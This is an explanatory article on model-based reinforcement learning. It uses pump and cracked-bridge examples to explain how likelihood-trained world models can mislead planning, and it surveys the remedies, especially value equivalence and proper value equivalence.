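# World models built to be accurate only where decisions depend on them

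## World models, policies and values

A world model is a learned function that predicts what follows from an action, either what an agent will observe next or only some internal representation of its situation. An agent, in this literature, is any program or machine that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a robot, a chess program or the controller of a heating system. A world model lets an agent try out an action before taking it. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, traces the idea back at least to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that living things hold working models of the physical world in their minds.

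Researchers disagree about what a world model should predict. The Shanghai team reports this disagreement across the field, and Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, report it in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. No model reproduces everything. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, gives the example of weather forecasting, where a mathematical model of the atmosphere captures the aspects that matter for the forecast.

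Researchers usually fit learned models to whatever the data contain. A smaller group trains models to be accurate only about what affects the agent's rewards and values. The best-known result is MuZero, a program that combines a learned model with a search over possible moves. The theory centres on value equivalence, a criterion for when two models count as the same for planning.

### The decision problem

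The usual formal description of an agent's situation is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state $s$ and takes an action $a$. It then receives a reward $r(s,a)$, a single number, and moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$, called the transition probability. The state must contain everything about the past that affects the future, so that the transition probabilities depend only on $s$ and $a$.

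A pump with two states, good and worn, is enough to show how world models, policies and values are related. The agent can run the pump in either state and can repair it when it is worn.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | run | 10 | good with probability 0.8, worn with probability 0.2 |
| worn | run | 4 | worn |
| worn | repair | −5 | good |

Rewards that arrive later count for less. A reward $i$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^i$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1. The pump example uses $\gamma = 0.9$ throughout, so a reward ten steps away counts about 35 percent as much as the same reward now.

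A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action in each state. Its value function is the expected discounted sum of future rewards from each state, as Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) define it in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. If $r_0$ is the reward at the first step, $r_1$ the reward at the second and so on, then

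$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\right],$$

where the agent starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on.

Under the policy that always runs the pump, a worn pump yields 4 at every step forever, so its value is 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + ... = 40. The agent seeks a policy that makes these values as high as possible.

### The Bellman operator

Adding up endless series by hand is hopeless in any problem much larger than the pump. The Bellman operator replaces the series with a calculation that looks one step ahead. It takes any guess $v$ at the values and turns it into a new guess:

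$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\right].$$

The expectation is over the actions that $\pi$ might take in $s$ and the states that might follow. The new estimate of a state's value is the expected immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state, according to the old estimate.

Suppose the first guess for the always-run policy is 50 for a good pump and 20 for a worn one. One update gives:

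- good: 10 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 20) = 10 + 0.9 × 44 = 49.6
- worn: 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22

The true values are about 61.4 and 40. The estimate for the good pump has moved away from its true value, from 50 to 49.6, because it depends on the guess for the worn pump, which was much too low. Still, the larger of the two errors has fallen from 20 to 18. In general, each application of the operator multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so repeated application converges to $v_\pi$ from any starting guess. Grimm and colleagues start from this standard result.

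Once the agent has values for one policy, it can look for a better one. For a worn pump, running is worth 40. Repairing costs 5 now and returns the pump to the good state, so it is worth −5 + 0.9 × 61.4, or about 50.3. Switching to repairing every worn pump raises the values of the good and worn states to about 77 and 64.

The agent usually doesn't have the table we have assumed so far, and knows neither $r$ nor $p$. Model-free methods estimate values directly from experience. Model-based methods, as Grimm and colleagues describe them, learn approximations $\tilde r$ and $\tilde p$ and use them in the same update in place of the true functions. Each learned model therefore defines its own Bellman operator, and applying that operator repeatedly leads to the values a policy would have if the environment behaved exactly as the model predicts.

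### Two uses of a learned model

In the basic loop that Wei and colleagues set out, an agent acts for a while and stores what happened, updates its model on the stored data, uses the model to update its policy, and then acts again. The policy update can take two quite different forms, which Alver and Precup (2022) define and compare in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

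Decision-time planning computes one action for the current state. The agent runs the model forward from that state, estimates how good the outcomes of different actions are, picks an action and usually discards the estimates. The comparison between running and repairing the worn pump was a very small case. Larger cases need rollouts, which are sequences of predicted steps that the agent makes by feeding the model its own predictions. An agent that plans a sequence of actions commonly carries out only the first, then plans again from the new observation. Zhu notes that this limits the damage from prediction errors.

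In background planning, the model generates simulated experience, and the agent trains a value function or a policy on it much as it would on real experience. When it acts, the agent only has to look up what it has already learned. Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture of 1990 was an early version that combined real experience, model learning, planning and acting in a single loop.

Decision-time planning is much slower than background planning at the moment of action, but the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that it lets engineers train the model on data without rewards and later use it to pursue any reward they choose. Alver and Precup found that background planning performed better when both methods took their older forms, with models and values stored as tables. In modern forms, decision-time planning did as well or better. One of their explanations is that modern decision-time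 planners update their value estimates only from real experience. A background planner also learns from experience generated by its model, so the model's errors can pass into the stored values.

### Models of observations and models of latent states

Few agents observe the state directly. A robot's camera image, for example, doesn't show what is behind a closed door. The agent therefore has to rely on its history $h_t$, the sequence of observations and actions so far.

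An observation-space model predicts the next observation $o_{t+1}$, such as a video frame or a set of sensor readings, from the history and the chosen action. A latent-space model uses an encoder to compress the history into an internal vector $z_t = \phi(h_t)$, called the latent state, and then predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes latent models as typically requiring less computation and being more useful for planning. One reason is that much of the signal in video, for example, comes from changes in light, texture, viewpoint and background that often have no bearing on the task.

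The encoder produces the latent state, which need not match the true state of the environment. In an extreme case described by Zhu, the encoder maps every history to the same constant, so the model can predict the next latent state perfectly but the prediction is useless. Something else in the training must therefore keep useful information in the latent state. PlaNet and Dreamer do this by requiring that the observation can be reconstructed from the latent state, so a latent model can still spend much of its capacity on how things look. Other designs drop that requirement and train the latent state to predict rewards or values instead.

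Researchers disagree about whether reconstruction is worthwhile. Yann LeCun holds that reconstructing pixels wastes capacity on irrelevant detail. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* agrees that exact pixels should not be the ultimate goal, but values reconstruction as a way to find out what the compression has lost. It also notes that a video generator can produce strikingly realistic futures and still be unreliable for control, while a model with a good compact state may render poor pictures. Zhu proposes a demanding standard for the latent state that does not refer to pictures. A latent state is sufficient for control if an agent that has only that state can do as well as the best agent with the full history.

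### Likelihood training and the behaviour policy

The usual way to train a world model is to make the recorded data as probable as possible under it. Given a data set $\mathcal{D}$ of transitions, each with a state, an action and the state that followed, likelihood training looks for the model parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\max_\theta \sum_{(s,a,s') \in \mathcal{D}} \log p_\theta(s' \mid s,a).$$

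If a good pump ran 100 times in the records and wore out in 20 of those runs, the best-fitting probability of wear is 0.2. Models of images apply the same principle to observations instead of states, and models that output a single prediction usually minimise the squared distance, or a similar distance, between the prediction and what happened. With plenty of data, maximising likelihood amounts to minimising the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the predicted distribution is from the true one. This average weights each state-action pair by how often it occurs in the data, and the formula does not include rewards or values.

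How often each pair of state and action appears in the data depends on the behaviour policy, the policy that collected the data. This may be the policy of a human demonstrator, an earlier version of the agent or the current agent. Suppose it always runs the pump. A new pump stays good for five steps on average and then stays worn, so a log of 1,000 steps from one new pump has about five entries for running a good pump, about 995 for running a worn one, and none for repair.

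A model's predictions about repair don't affect how well it fits that log. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that a repaired pump stays worn. The one-step comparison then gives −5 + 0.9 × 40 = 31 for repairing and 40 for running, so the agent keeps running a pump it should repair.

Repair is off-path in this example, meaning it is among the states and actions that the current policy rarely or never reaches. An agent that has settled on running may still have data on repair, either from a time when it repaired pumps at random or from another policy. But when an agent learns mainly from its own recent behaviour, what is off-path is largely what is missing from the data. Planning then requires the model to predict the results of actions it has little data on, because the purpose of planning is to consider actions other than the habitual ones.

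Wei and colleagues quote a bound that puts the dependence in mathematical form. Write $J_M(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy $\pi$ in the real environment and $J_{\hat M}(\pi)$ for its expected return in the learned model. Then

$$\left|J_{\hat M}(\pi) - J_M(\pi)\right| \le \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\sqrt{\epsilon_{\hat M}} + 2\sqrt{\epsilon_\pi}\right),$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a reward, $\epsilon_{\hat M}$ bounds the model's average error on the behaviour policy's data, and $\epsilon_\pi$ bounds how far $\pi$ departs from the behaviour policy in any state. Likelihood training shrinks the first of the two error terms and does nothing for the second. For a policy that repairs pumps, judged on data from one that never does, $\epsilon_\pi$ is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

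The bound is also very loose. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and both errors at only 0.01, the right-hand side is about $38 R_{\max}$, but two returns can differ by at most $20 R_{\max}$. The bound is more useful for showing what the error depends on than for predicting its size.

### What a limited model should get right

More data would fill some of these gaps, but Wei and colleagues point out that in complex environments a model's error may not fall to zero even with unlimited data, because the model has limited capacity or the wrong form. Training then determines where the errors fall. Grimm and colleagues argue that the model should use its limited capacity to represent what planning will use. A planner may need little from its model. Alver and Precup, for example, define a class of models that only have to rank policies correctly. Whichever of two policies does better in the model must do at least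 as well as the other in the environment. Many models meet this requirement for a single pair of policies, but each further policy adds conditions, so fewer models meet them all.

The case for a broader model is that purposes change. A model fitted to one reward and a handful of policies may be useless for the next task, whereas a model trained without rewards can serve goals that nobody had in mind when the data was collected. When a model can't be accurate about everything, what it is accurate about is not always chosen deliberately. The designer makes part of the choice by picking the training loss, and the behaviour policy determines another part through the data it collects. If the loss refers to values, the agent's current value estimates also affect what the model learns, and those estimates may be wrong.

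## Why a model with high likelihood can support bad decisions

Objective mismatch is the gap between the measure that designers train a model on, usually likelihood, and the quality of the decisions an agent makes with that model. The argument that likelihood training invites such a gap rests on these premises:

1. A model has limited capacity and learns from limited data, so it will be wrong about something.
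2. Capturing any predictable detail of the data raises a model's likelihood, whether or not the detail has a use.
3. The choice between actions depends on only a few of those details.

When a model lacks the capacity to represent every detail, likelihood training drops the details whose omission lowers likelihood least. How much an omission lowers likelihood depends on how often the detail helps prediction and how much uncertainty it removes, not on rewards. If this is right, a model can reach the highest likelihood its capacity allows and still be wrong about the details that determine which action is best.

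### The cracked bridge

Suppose a robot comes to a bridge at every step and can either cross it or take a detour. The background pattern alternates between two colours from one step to the next. On 10 percent of steps, the bridge has a visible crack. A bridge always fails if it is cracked and always holds otherwise. The robot's reward is 1 for crossing a bridge that holds, −20 for crossing one that fails, and 0 for taking the detour.

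The robot's model has to predict the next colour and whether the bridge would hold, but it can track only one variable, either the pattern or the crack. Its training data come from a behaviour policy that always crossed, so every record shows whether the bridge held.

The loss at each step is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened, measured in nats. A model that ignores the pattern can do no better than give each colour a probability of one half, which costs ln 2 = 0.693 nats per step. A model that ignores the crack does best by giving every bridge a 10 percent chance of failure. On average this costs

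$$-0.1 \ln 0.1 - 0.9 \ln 0.9 = 0.325 \text{ nats}.$$

| Variable tracked | Loss per step | What the robot does | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| pattern | 0.325 | always detours | 0 |
| crack | 0.693 | crosses unless it sees a crack | 0.9 |

Likelihood training selects the model that tracks the pattern. Under that model, crossing any bridge gives an average reward of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, so the robot never crosses. The model's overall failure rate is correct, and so is its estimate of −1.1 per step for always crossing. But its estimate for crossing only uncracked bridges is −0.99 per step, when the true value is 0.9.

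Raising the penalty for a failure from 20 to 20 million would not change either loss. If cracks appeared on only 1 percent of steps, the loss from ignoring them would fall to 0.056 nats. The loss also depends on the behaviour policy. If that policy had crossed on only one step in five, the records would show what happened to a bridge only a fifth as often, and the loss from ignoring the crack would be 0.065 nats per step. A model with room for both variables would have no loss, and the robot would earn 0.9.

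### The experiments that named the problem

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) coined the term "objective mismatch" in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They traced the problem to system identification, the engineering practice of fitting a model to a physical system before controlling it. Engineers design test inputs that cover the system's whole range, and they assume practically unlimited data. Reinforcement learning adopted the same likelihood objective, but its agents are supposed to learn from few trials, and their data cluster along the paths that lead to the goal.

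The experiments used PETS, an algorithm that trains neural networks to output a probability distribution over the next state. It plans by sampling many action sequences, keeping the ones that do best in the model and sampling again around them. Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 models for cartpole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, and 2,400 for half-cheetah, in which a two-legged figure learns to run. They measured each model's likelihood on three data sets and the average reward over ten trials of planning with it. Lambert and colleagues report these correlations between likelihood and reward:

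| Data used to measure likelihood | Cartpole | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| expert behaviour | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| behaviour of PETS itself | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| points spread over the whole state space | −0.06 | 0.19 |

Lambert and colleagues argue that the correlation would be perfect if the usual assumptions held. That standard is strict, since noisy rewards or a nonlinear relationship would also pull the correlation below 1. They attribute the odd distribution behind the 0.07 correlation to early half-cheetah trials from which the agent could not recover. Still, likelihood on the widest data was almost useless for predicting which cartpole models would work, and likelihood on the agent's own data was only moderately useful.

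Their most direct test altered a single cartpole model that earned a reward of 176, close to the maximum of 180. An optimiser searched for changes to the last layer of the network, about 1 percent of its parameters, that would lower the reward, with a large penalty for any loss of likelihood on held-out data. The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood rose slightly. Along an expert trajectory, the action sequences planned with the original and altered models looked much alike except for a peak at one time step. Because the optimiser was set up to find a bad model, the result shows that such models exist very close to good ones, but not how often ordinary training produces them.

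In another experiment, on data coverage, cartpole models learning from the agent's own behaviour soon became worse at predicting points from the wider state space. When Lambert and colleagues asked the planner to hold the cart at new positions, it did well near the original target and worse further away, where there was less data. Adding thousands of irrelevant transitions from random movement slowed learning, which fits the premise that modelling some details leaves less capacity for others.

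As a remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave each training point a weight that fell exponentially with its distance from an expert trajectory. This improved cartpole performance with small data sets, but the results varied more with larger ones. Performance also declined when all the training points lay too close to the expert's path, because the planner strays from that path and needs the model to cover nearby states. The method requires the optimal trajectory in advance, which an agent usually lacks. Weighting points by reward would avoid this requirement, but Lambert and colleagues expected that it would make the model accurate mainly near the target and neglect the route there.

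### What later experiments confirmed and revised

Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, continued training a latent-space model on PushT, a simulated block-pushing task. They measured error in physical units by using a separate decoder to convert latent states into positions. The first pass through the data cut one-step error by 32 percent and raised planning success from 90.0 to 94.4 percent. Four more passes cut the remaining error by 11 percent, but success ended at 94.7 percent. Across fifteen checkpoints, one from each of the five passes in three training runs, the correlation between error and success was −0.010.

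Success rates above 90 percent leave little room for improvement, so Cheung and He looked separately at starting positions where training data were sparse. Success there rose from 80 to 89 percent after the first pass and then also stopped rising. In TwoRoom, a navigation task, cutting error by 93 percent produced no detectable gain in success. The tests could not detect differences smaller than about 4 to 7 percentage points, and all the models came from one small architecture. They could therefore have missed a slight benefit from the later training, but the results show that planning does not improve at a fixed rate as error falls.

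Other experiments show that prediction error can be a poor guide to how well a model supports planning. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), the checkpoint with the lowest one-step error was the worst planner of the three tested, although the checkpoints also differed in how much history they received. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) describes two models whose total errors were within 1 percent of each other but whose success rates differed by 60 percentage points.

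One reason is that planning compares actions, and much of a model's error can be common to all of them. Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, separated the two parts. From one starting state they took $K$ action sequences and compared the predicted outcome of each with its encoded real outcome. If $e_i$ is the predicted outcome of sequence $i$ minus the real one, and $\bar e$ is the average of these errors, the mean squared error splits exactly:

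$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \|e_i\|^2 = \|\bar e\|^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \|e_i - \bar e\|^2.$$

The first term on the right is the error shared by all the actions, and the second is the error in how their outcomes differ. The shared error was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. But in six of those 14, correcting only the error in the differences improved the ranking of actions more than correcting only the shared error, even though it left more total error.

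An error shared by every predicted outcome can still do harm, because moving them all in the same direction can change which one lies nearest the goal. In a separate study, Min and colleagues used another model and a different way of choosing the action, and found that correcting the shared error was the better repair on two tasks. They also report an extreme case in which removing the part of the training loss that keeps latent states spread out made the representation collapse. Prediction error fell by a factor of about ten thousand, but planning success fell on every task.

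Some of these failures have causes other than the model's training objective. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) attributes failures to the planner's goal measure, the squared distance between latent states. Beyond a certain range, this measure stopped increasing with true distance, so a step away from the goal could look like progress, even though the latent state encoded position almost perfectly. On one of their tasks, Min and colleagues similarly found that latent distance to the goal was barely useful for ranking actions even when they computed it from real outcomes, so no improvement in the model's predictions would have helped there.

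### When likelihood is enough

Likelihood training also has a theoretical defence, which starts from the simulation lemma. This result relates a model's one-step errors to its error about a policy's return. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, states it for a known reward function. Write $p$ for the true transition probabilities, $\hat p$ for the model's, and $\hat v_\pi$ for the value function that policy $\pi$ has in the model. Let $d_\pi$ be the share of discounted time that $\pi$ spends on each state-action pair in the real environment. Then

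$$\left|J_{\hat M}(\pi) - J_M(\pi)\right| = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_\pi}\left[\sum_{s'} \big(\hat p(s' \mid s,a) - p(s' \mid s,a)\big)\,\hat v_\pi(s')\right]\right|.$$

The proof replaces the model's transitions with real ones, one step at a time. Each replacement changes the expected value of the next state by the inner sum, and the discounted changes add up to the gap.

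A looser form leaves the values out. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, no return exceeds $V_{\max} = R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, and

$$\left|J_{\hat M}(\pi) - J_M(\pi)\right| \le \frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_\pi}\left[\sum_{s'} \big|\hat p(s' \mid s,a) - p(s' \mid s,a)\big|\right].$$

The sum is now twice the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Likelihood training can make this distance small because it reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and by Pinsker's inequality the total variation distance is at most the square root of half that divergence.

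Two conditions complete the guarantee. The model class must contain the true transition probabilities, so that enough data can bring the average divergence $\epsilon$ towards zero. The data must also cover the policy, meaning that no state-action pair is more than $C$ times as common under $\pi$ as in the data. Combining Jiang's steps then gives

$$\left|J_{\hat M}(\pi) - J_M(\pi)\right| \le \frac{C\,V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{2\epsilon}.$$

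If the model's estimate of each relevant policy's value is off by at most $\delta$, the policy that looks best in the model falls short of the truly best one by at most $2\delta$. The data then have to cover both policies. It is hard to ensure that they cover the policy the planner chooses, because an agent may seek out the few states where an otherwise accurate model is wrong (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2022, *Mismatched No More*).

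Jiang uses the lemma to question a common explanation, that learned models fail because small errors compound over long rollouts. For a given one-step error, the bound grows only in proportion to the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, while popular model-free methods often have a quadratic dependence on the horizon when they are used to find a policy. Jiang suspects that the one-step errors themselves are the problem. Many deep-learning systems predict a single next state and minimise its squared distance from the real one, but a small distance in, say, pixels doesn't imply a small total variation distance. The predicted image may be one that the real system could never produce. Squared distance is a sound measure if the model's value function is smooth, so that nearby states have similar values, as in the standard linear control problem.

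This explanation covers only part of what Lambert and colleagues found, because most of their models were probabilistic and trained for likelihood. A more promising explanation is that the conditions of the guarantee may not have held. Their agents' data did not cover the wider state space, and nothing ensured that the networks could represent the true dynamics. The altered cartpole model doesn't contradict the guarantee either, because the guarantee depends on how far a model is from the truth, which can't be determined from a likelihood score alone.

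The defence therefore succeeds when the model has ample capacity and the data cover the relevant policies, because the critique's first premise then fails. Outside those conditions, the exact form of the lemma supports the critique. The pump model that wrongly predicts that a repaired pump stays worn is an example. It correctly values the policy of always running a good pump at 61.4, because that policy never makes a repair. But it values the policy of repairing worn pumps at 3.6 instead of 77.1. Starting from a good pump, that policy spends about 15 percent of its discounted time on repairs. For each repair, the model assigns the next state a value of −50 instead of 3.6, its own value for a good pump. Multiplying this difference of 53.6 by 0.1525, the share of time spent on repairs, and by $\gamma/(1-\gamma) = 9$ gives the whole gap of about 73.5 between the policy's true value and the model's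 estimate.

On the bridge, the model that tracks the crack gives each colour a probability of one half, although one of them is certain to appear. The absolute differences between its probabilities and the true ones therefore sum to 1 at every step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the looser bound allows an error of $10 V_{\max}$, ten times the largest possible difference between two returns. The exact form gives zero, because the next state has the same value whichever colour appears. Errors of opposite sign can also cancel. The model that tracks the pattern gives values that are too high for cracked bridges and too low for sound ones, but its value for the policy of always crossing is correct.

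### Four kinds of remedy

In the exact form, the effect of a model error on a policy depends on how often the policy encounters the error and how much the error changes the value of what follows. Methods for reducing objective mismatch address one or both of these factors. Wei and colleagues reviewed 46 papers that propose such methods and sorted them into four categories.

Distribution correction mainly addresses how often the policy encounters model errors. Most of these methods still maximise likelihood, but give more weight to data that resemble what the current policy would produce. One version weights each state-action pair by its frequency under the current policy divided by its frequency under the behaviour policy. Lambert's weighting by distance from an expert path is similar. Such weighting works when the important and unimportant details occur in different places. On the bridge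 they occur together, so the pattern would keep its advantage. Once the robot always detours, weighting by its current behaviour would even remove the crossings, which are the only records that show what a crack means.

Control-as-inference methods train the model and the policy with a single objective. They assume that the agent will behave optimally and infer which trajectories are probable as a result. In one such method, the best model multiplies the true probability of each next state by the exponential of that state's value, then rescales the results to sum to 1. This model is deliberately optimistic, and a penalty in the objective discourages the policy from relying on predictions that depart from the real environment. Eysenbach and colleagues proposed a method of this kind, and their model tended to place goals closer than they really were, which helps an agent that rarely receives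 a reward.

Differentiable planning makes the planner part of the program being trained. The planner computes an action or a value from the model, the program measures how good the result was in the real environment, and the training procedure calculates how each model parameter affected that measurement. This is the most direct way to train a model for its purpose, but every update has to account for how the plan would change. In one comparison cited by Wei and colleagues, a method of this kind beat likelihood training on cartpole and a simulated robot task when the researchers restricted the network or added distracting inputs, which are the conditions where an advantage is expected under the critique.

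Value equivalence, the category with the most papers in the review, addresses the other part of the lemma. It allows the model to differ from the environment in any way that leaves the relevant value calculations unchanged, so a model of the bridge could ignore the background. The exact form of the lemma can't be used directly as a training loss for this purpose, because it applies to one policy at a time and uses that policy's values in the learned model, and both the planner's policy and those values change during training. The designer therefore has to choose the policies and value functions for which the model should be accurate.

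## Value equivalence: which models count as the same for planning

Value equivalence makes the choice of policies and functions part of the definition. Grimm and colleagues start from a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$, each of which assigns a number to every state. A model consists of a reward function and transition probabilities. Write $\mathcal{T}_\pi$ for one model's Bellman operator under policy $\pi$, and $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$ for the other model's. The two models are value equivalent for these sets if

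$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v = \mathcal{T}_\pi v$$

whichever policy $\pi$ from $\Pi$ and function $v$ from $\mathcal{V}$ one picks. Usually one of the two is the environment itself, so a value-equivalent model is one that gives the correct one-step update for every chosen policy and function. The functions don't have to be the value functions of any policy. They can also be the rough guesses that a planner works with on its way to an answer.

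For example, the pump model that wrongly predicts that a repaired pump stays worn is value equivalent to the environment for the policy that always runs the pump. This holds for any set of functions, because that policy's Bellman operator never uses the prediction about repair. For the policy that repairs worn pumps, a single function can be enough to detect the error. If the function is 50 for a good pump and 20 for a worn one, the correct update for a worn pump is −5 + 0.9 × 50 = 40, but the model gives −5 + 0.9 × 20 = 13. With a function that has the same value in both states, the two updates would be equal and the error would go undetected.

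### How the class shrinks

Each policy or function added to the sets gives a model more equations to satisfy, so the class of equivalent models shrinks or stays the same. The true model satisfies all the equations, so it belongs to the class if the agent can represent it.

When the sets contain all policies and all functions, only the true model is value equivalent to the environment. If a policy chooses action $a$ in state $s$, its update of the zero function at $s$ is the reward $r(s,a)$. Its update of the function that is 1 in state $s'$ and 0 elsewhere is $r(s,a) + \gamma\, p(s' \mid s,a)$. A model that gets both updates right has the correct reward and the correct probability of reaching $s'$, and the same argument applies to every state and action. If the agent can't represent the true model, none of the models it can represent qualify. The criterion therefore helps only if the designer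 can leave out some policies or functions.

Many of the equations are redundant. The Bellman update of the average of two functions is the average of their updates, so a model that is right about both functions is right about their average. Grimm and colleagues prove that equivalence for a finite set of functions extends to the set's span, which is all weighted sums of those functions. The weights can be anything if the model's rewards are correct, but they must sum to 1 if the rewards may be wrong. Equivalence also extends to any policy whose action probabilities in each state are a weighted sum of the chosen policies' probabilities, with weights that can vary by state.

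To cover all policies, it is enough to use one policy per action, each always taking that action. The functions only need to span the value functions the planner will use. If an agent computes values as weighted sums of fixed features, those features can serve as the set of functions. For example, an agent that groups states into clusters and gives each cluster a single value can't tell apart two models with the same rewards and the same probabilities of moving between clusters.

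### A count of what remains free

Suppose an environment has 10 states and 4 actions, the rewards are known, and any action in any state can lead to any state. Each of the 40 state-action pairs has 10 next-state probabilities that sum to 1, so 9 are free, and the transitions have 360 free parameters.

One deterministic policy and one non-constant function give one equation per state:

$$\sum_{s'} \tilde p(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, v(s') = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, v(s').$$

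These 10 equations fix 10 of the 360 numbers. Of the remaining 350, 80 concern the actions the policy takes, 8 for each state. The other 270 concern the 30 state-action pairs the policy never uses.

| Policies | Functions | Numbers fixed | Numbers left free |
|---|---|---|---|
| one deterministic | one | 10 | 350 |
| one deterministic | nine | 90 | 270 |
| four, one per action | one | 40 | 320 |
| four, one per action | nine | 360 | 0 |

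The nine functions have to be linearly independent of each other and of the constant functions. A tenth would add nothing, because it would be a combination of those nine and a constant, which has the same expected value under any probabilities. In the second row, the model is right about one policy's actions but can predict anything about the rest, and only adding another policy, not more functions, can constrain those predictions.

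A single policy that chooses among all four actions at random would not help much either. It still gives one equation per state and function, and that equation constrains only the average over the four actions, so an overestimate for one action can offset an underestimate for another.

Grimm and colleagues give a general upper bound on the number of free dimensions, $|\mathcal{S}|(|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}| - mk)$ for $m$ independent policies and $k$ independent functions. For one policy and one function it gives 10 × (40 − 1) = 390, more than the 360 numbers that were originally free. The bound is loose because it leaves out the constraint that probabilities sum to 1. The exact count depends on every next state being possible. If an action were certain to lead to the one state where $v$ is highest, only one set of probabilities would give the correct expected value, so a single equation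 would fix all nine numbers.

### When maximum likelihood misses an equivalent model

A larger class of acceptable models improves the chance that a limited agent can represent one of them. But Grimm and colleagues prove that the maximum-likelihood model can lie outside the value-equivalent class even when the agent could represent a model inside it, so likelihood training may not find an acceptable model.

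They illustrate the point with an environment of three states and two actions. Every transition into state 1 pays a reward of 1. From states 2 and 3, both actions lead back to state 1, so only the choice in state 1 matters. The agent's model has one adjustable number $\theta$ per action and has to give the three possible next states the probabilities $(1-\theta)/2$, $\theta$ and $(1-\theta)/2$. With slightly simpler numbers than theirs, the probabilities of moving from state 1 to states 1, 2 and 3 are:

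| | Action a | Action b | Action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| environment | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | a |
| maximum-likelihood model | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | b |
| value-equivalent model | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | a |

The best policy stays in state 1 as often as possible. Maximum likelihood matches the probability of reaching state 2 and splits the remaining probability equally, which halves the estimated chance that action a returns the agent to state 1. An agent that plans with this model chooses b and earns an average of 0.625 per step, while choosing a would earn 0.667. The value-equivalent model assigns zero probability to an event that happens half the time, which is the worst possible error when measured by likelihood, but the error is harmless because states 2 and 3 have the same value under every policy.

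A single function, equal to 1 in state 1 and 0 elsewhere, is enough to select the better model here. If a planner's first guess gives states 2 and 3 the same value, so does every later guess, and each of these guesses is a linear combination of that function and a constant. In the original numbers, action a returns to state 1 with probability 0.6, which none of the agent's models can match, so none is exactly equivalent. The closest one still leads to the right action, and the maximum-likelihood model still leads to the wrong one.

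The same researchers collected a million transitions using random actions, trained models of limited capacity on them, planned with each model and measured how well the resulting policy performed in the environment. They trained one set of models to maximise likelihood and the other to minimise the difference between the model's Bellman updates and updates estimated from the data. Two of the environments were small enough for tabular models: Four Rooms, in which an agent walks through a gridded house to a rewarded square, and Catch, in which a paddle has to intercept a falling ball. In these two, the researchers limited capacity by requiring the next-state distributions for each action to be mixtures of a few shared distributions. For cart-pole, they used neural networks with a similar restriction, and they trained the comparison model to minimise the squared distance between predicted and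 actual next states instead of maximising likelihood.

The value-equivalent models led to better policies in nearly all of these comparisons, and the difference was greatest when capacity was smallest. This supports the argument that limited capacity should go to what planning uses. But the experiments had two advantages that an agent still learning lacks. Random actions produced data on every action, and in one group of experiments the functions were the exact value functions of random policies, which the researchers computed from the true environment. The cart-pole experiments were more realistic because their functions were randomly initialised neural networks, with five new ones at each training step.

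### Proper value equivalence

Choosing functions is hard without knowing in advance what a planner will compute. In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) remove this choice by comparing the results of many updates instead of one. A model is order-$k$ value equivalent if $k$ successive applications of its Bellman operator give the correct result for every chosen policy and function, even if the intermediate results are wrong. As $k$ increases, errors have more steps in which to cancel.

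Suppose an environment has two states, A and B, and one action, which always moves the agent to the other state. The reward is 1 for leaving A and 0 for leaving B. Suppose also that in a model of this environment the agent never moves, and receives 0.526 at every step in A or 0.474 at every step in B. With $\gamma = 0.9$, two steps from A give a discounted reward of 0.526 + 0.9 × 0.526 = 1 in the model, the same as in the environment, and the agent ends in A in both. Two steps from B give 0.9 and end in B in both. The model is therefore order-2 equivalent for every function, although each of its one-step predictions is wrong.

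As $k$ grows, the updates converge to the policy's value function, so the starting function drops out and the condition becomes

$$\tilde v_\pi = v_\pi \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi.$$

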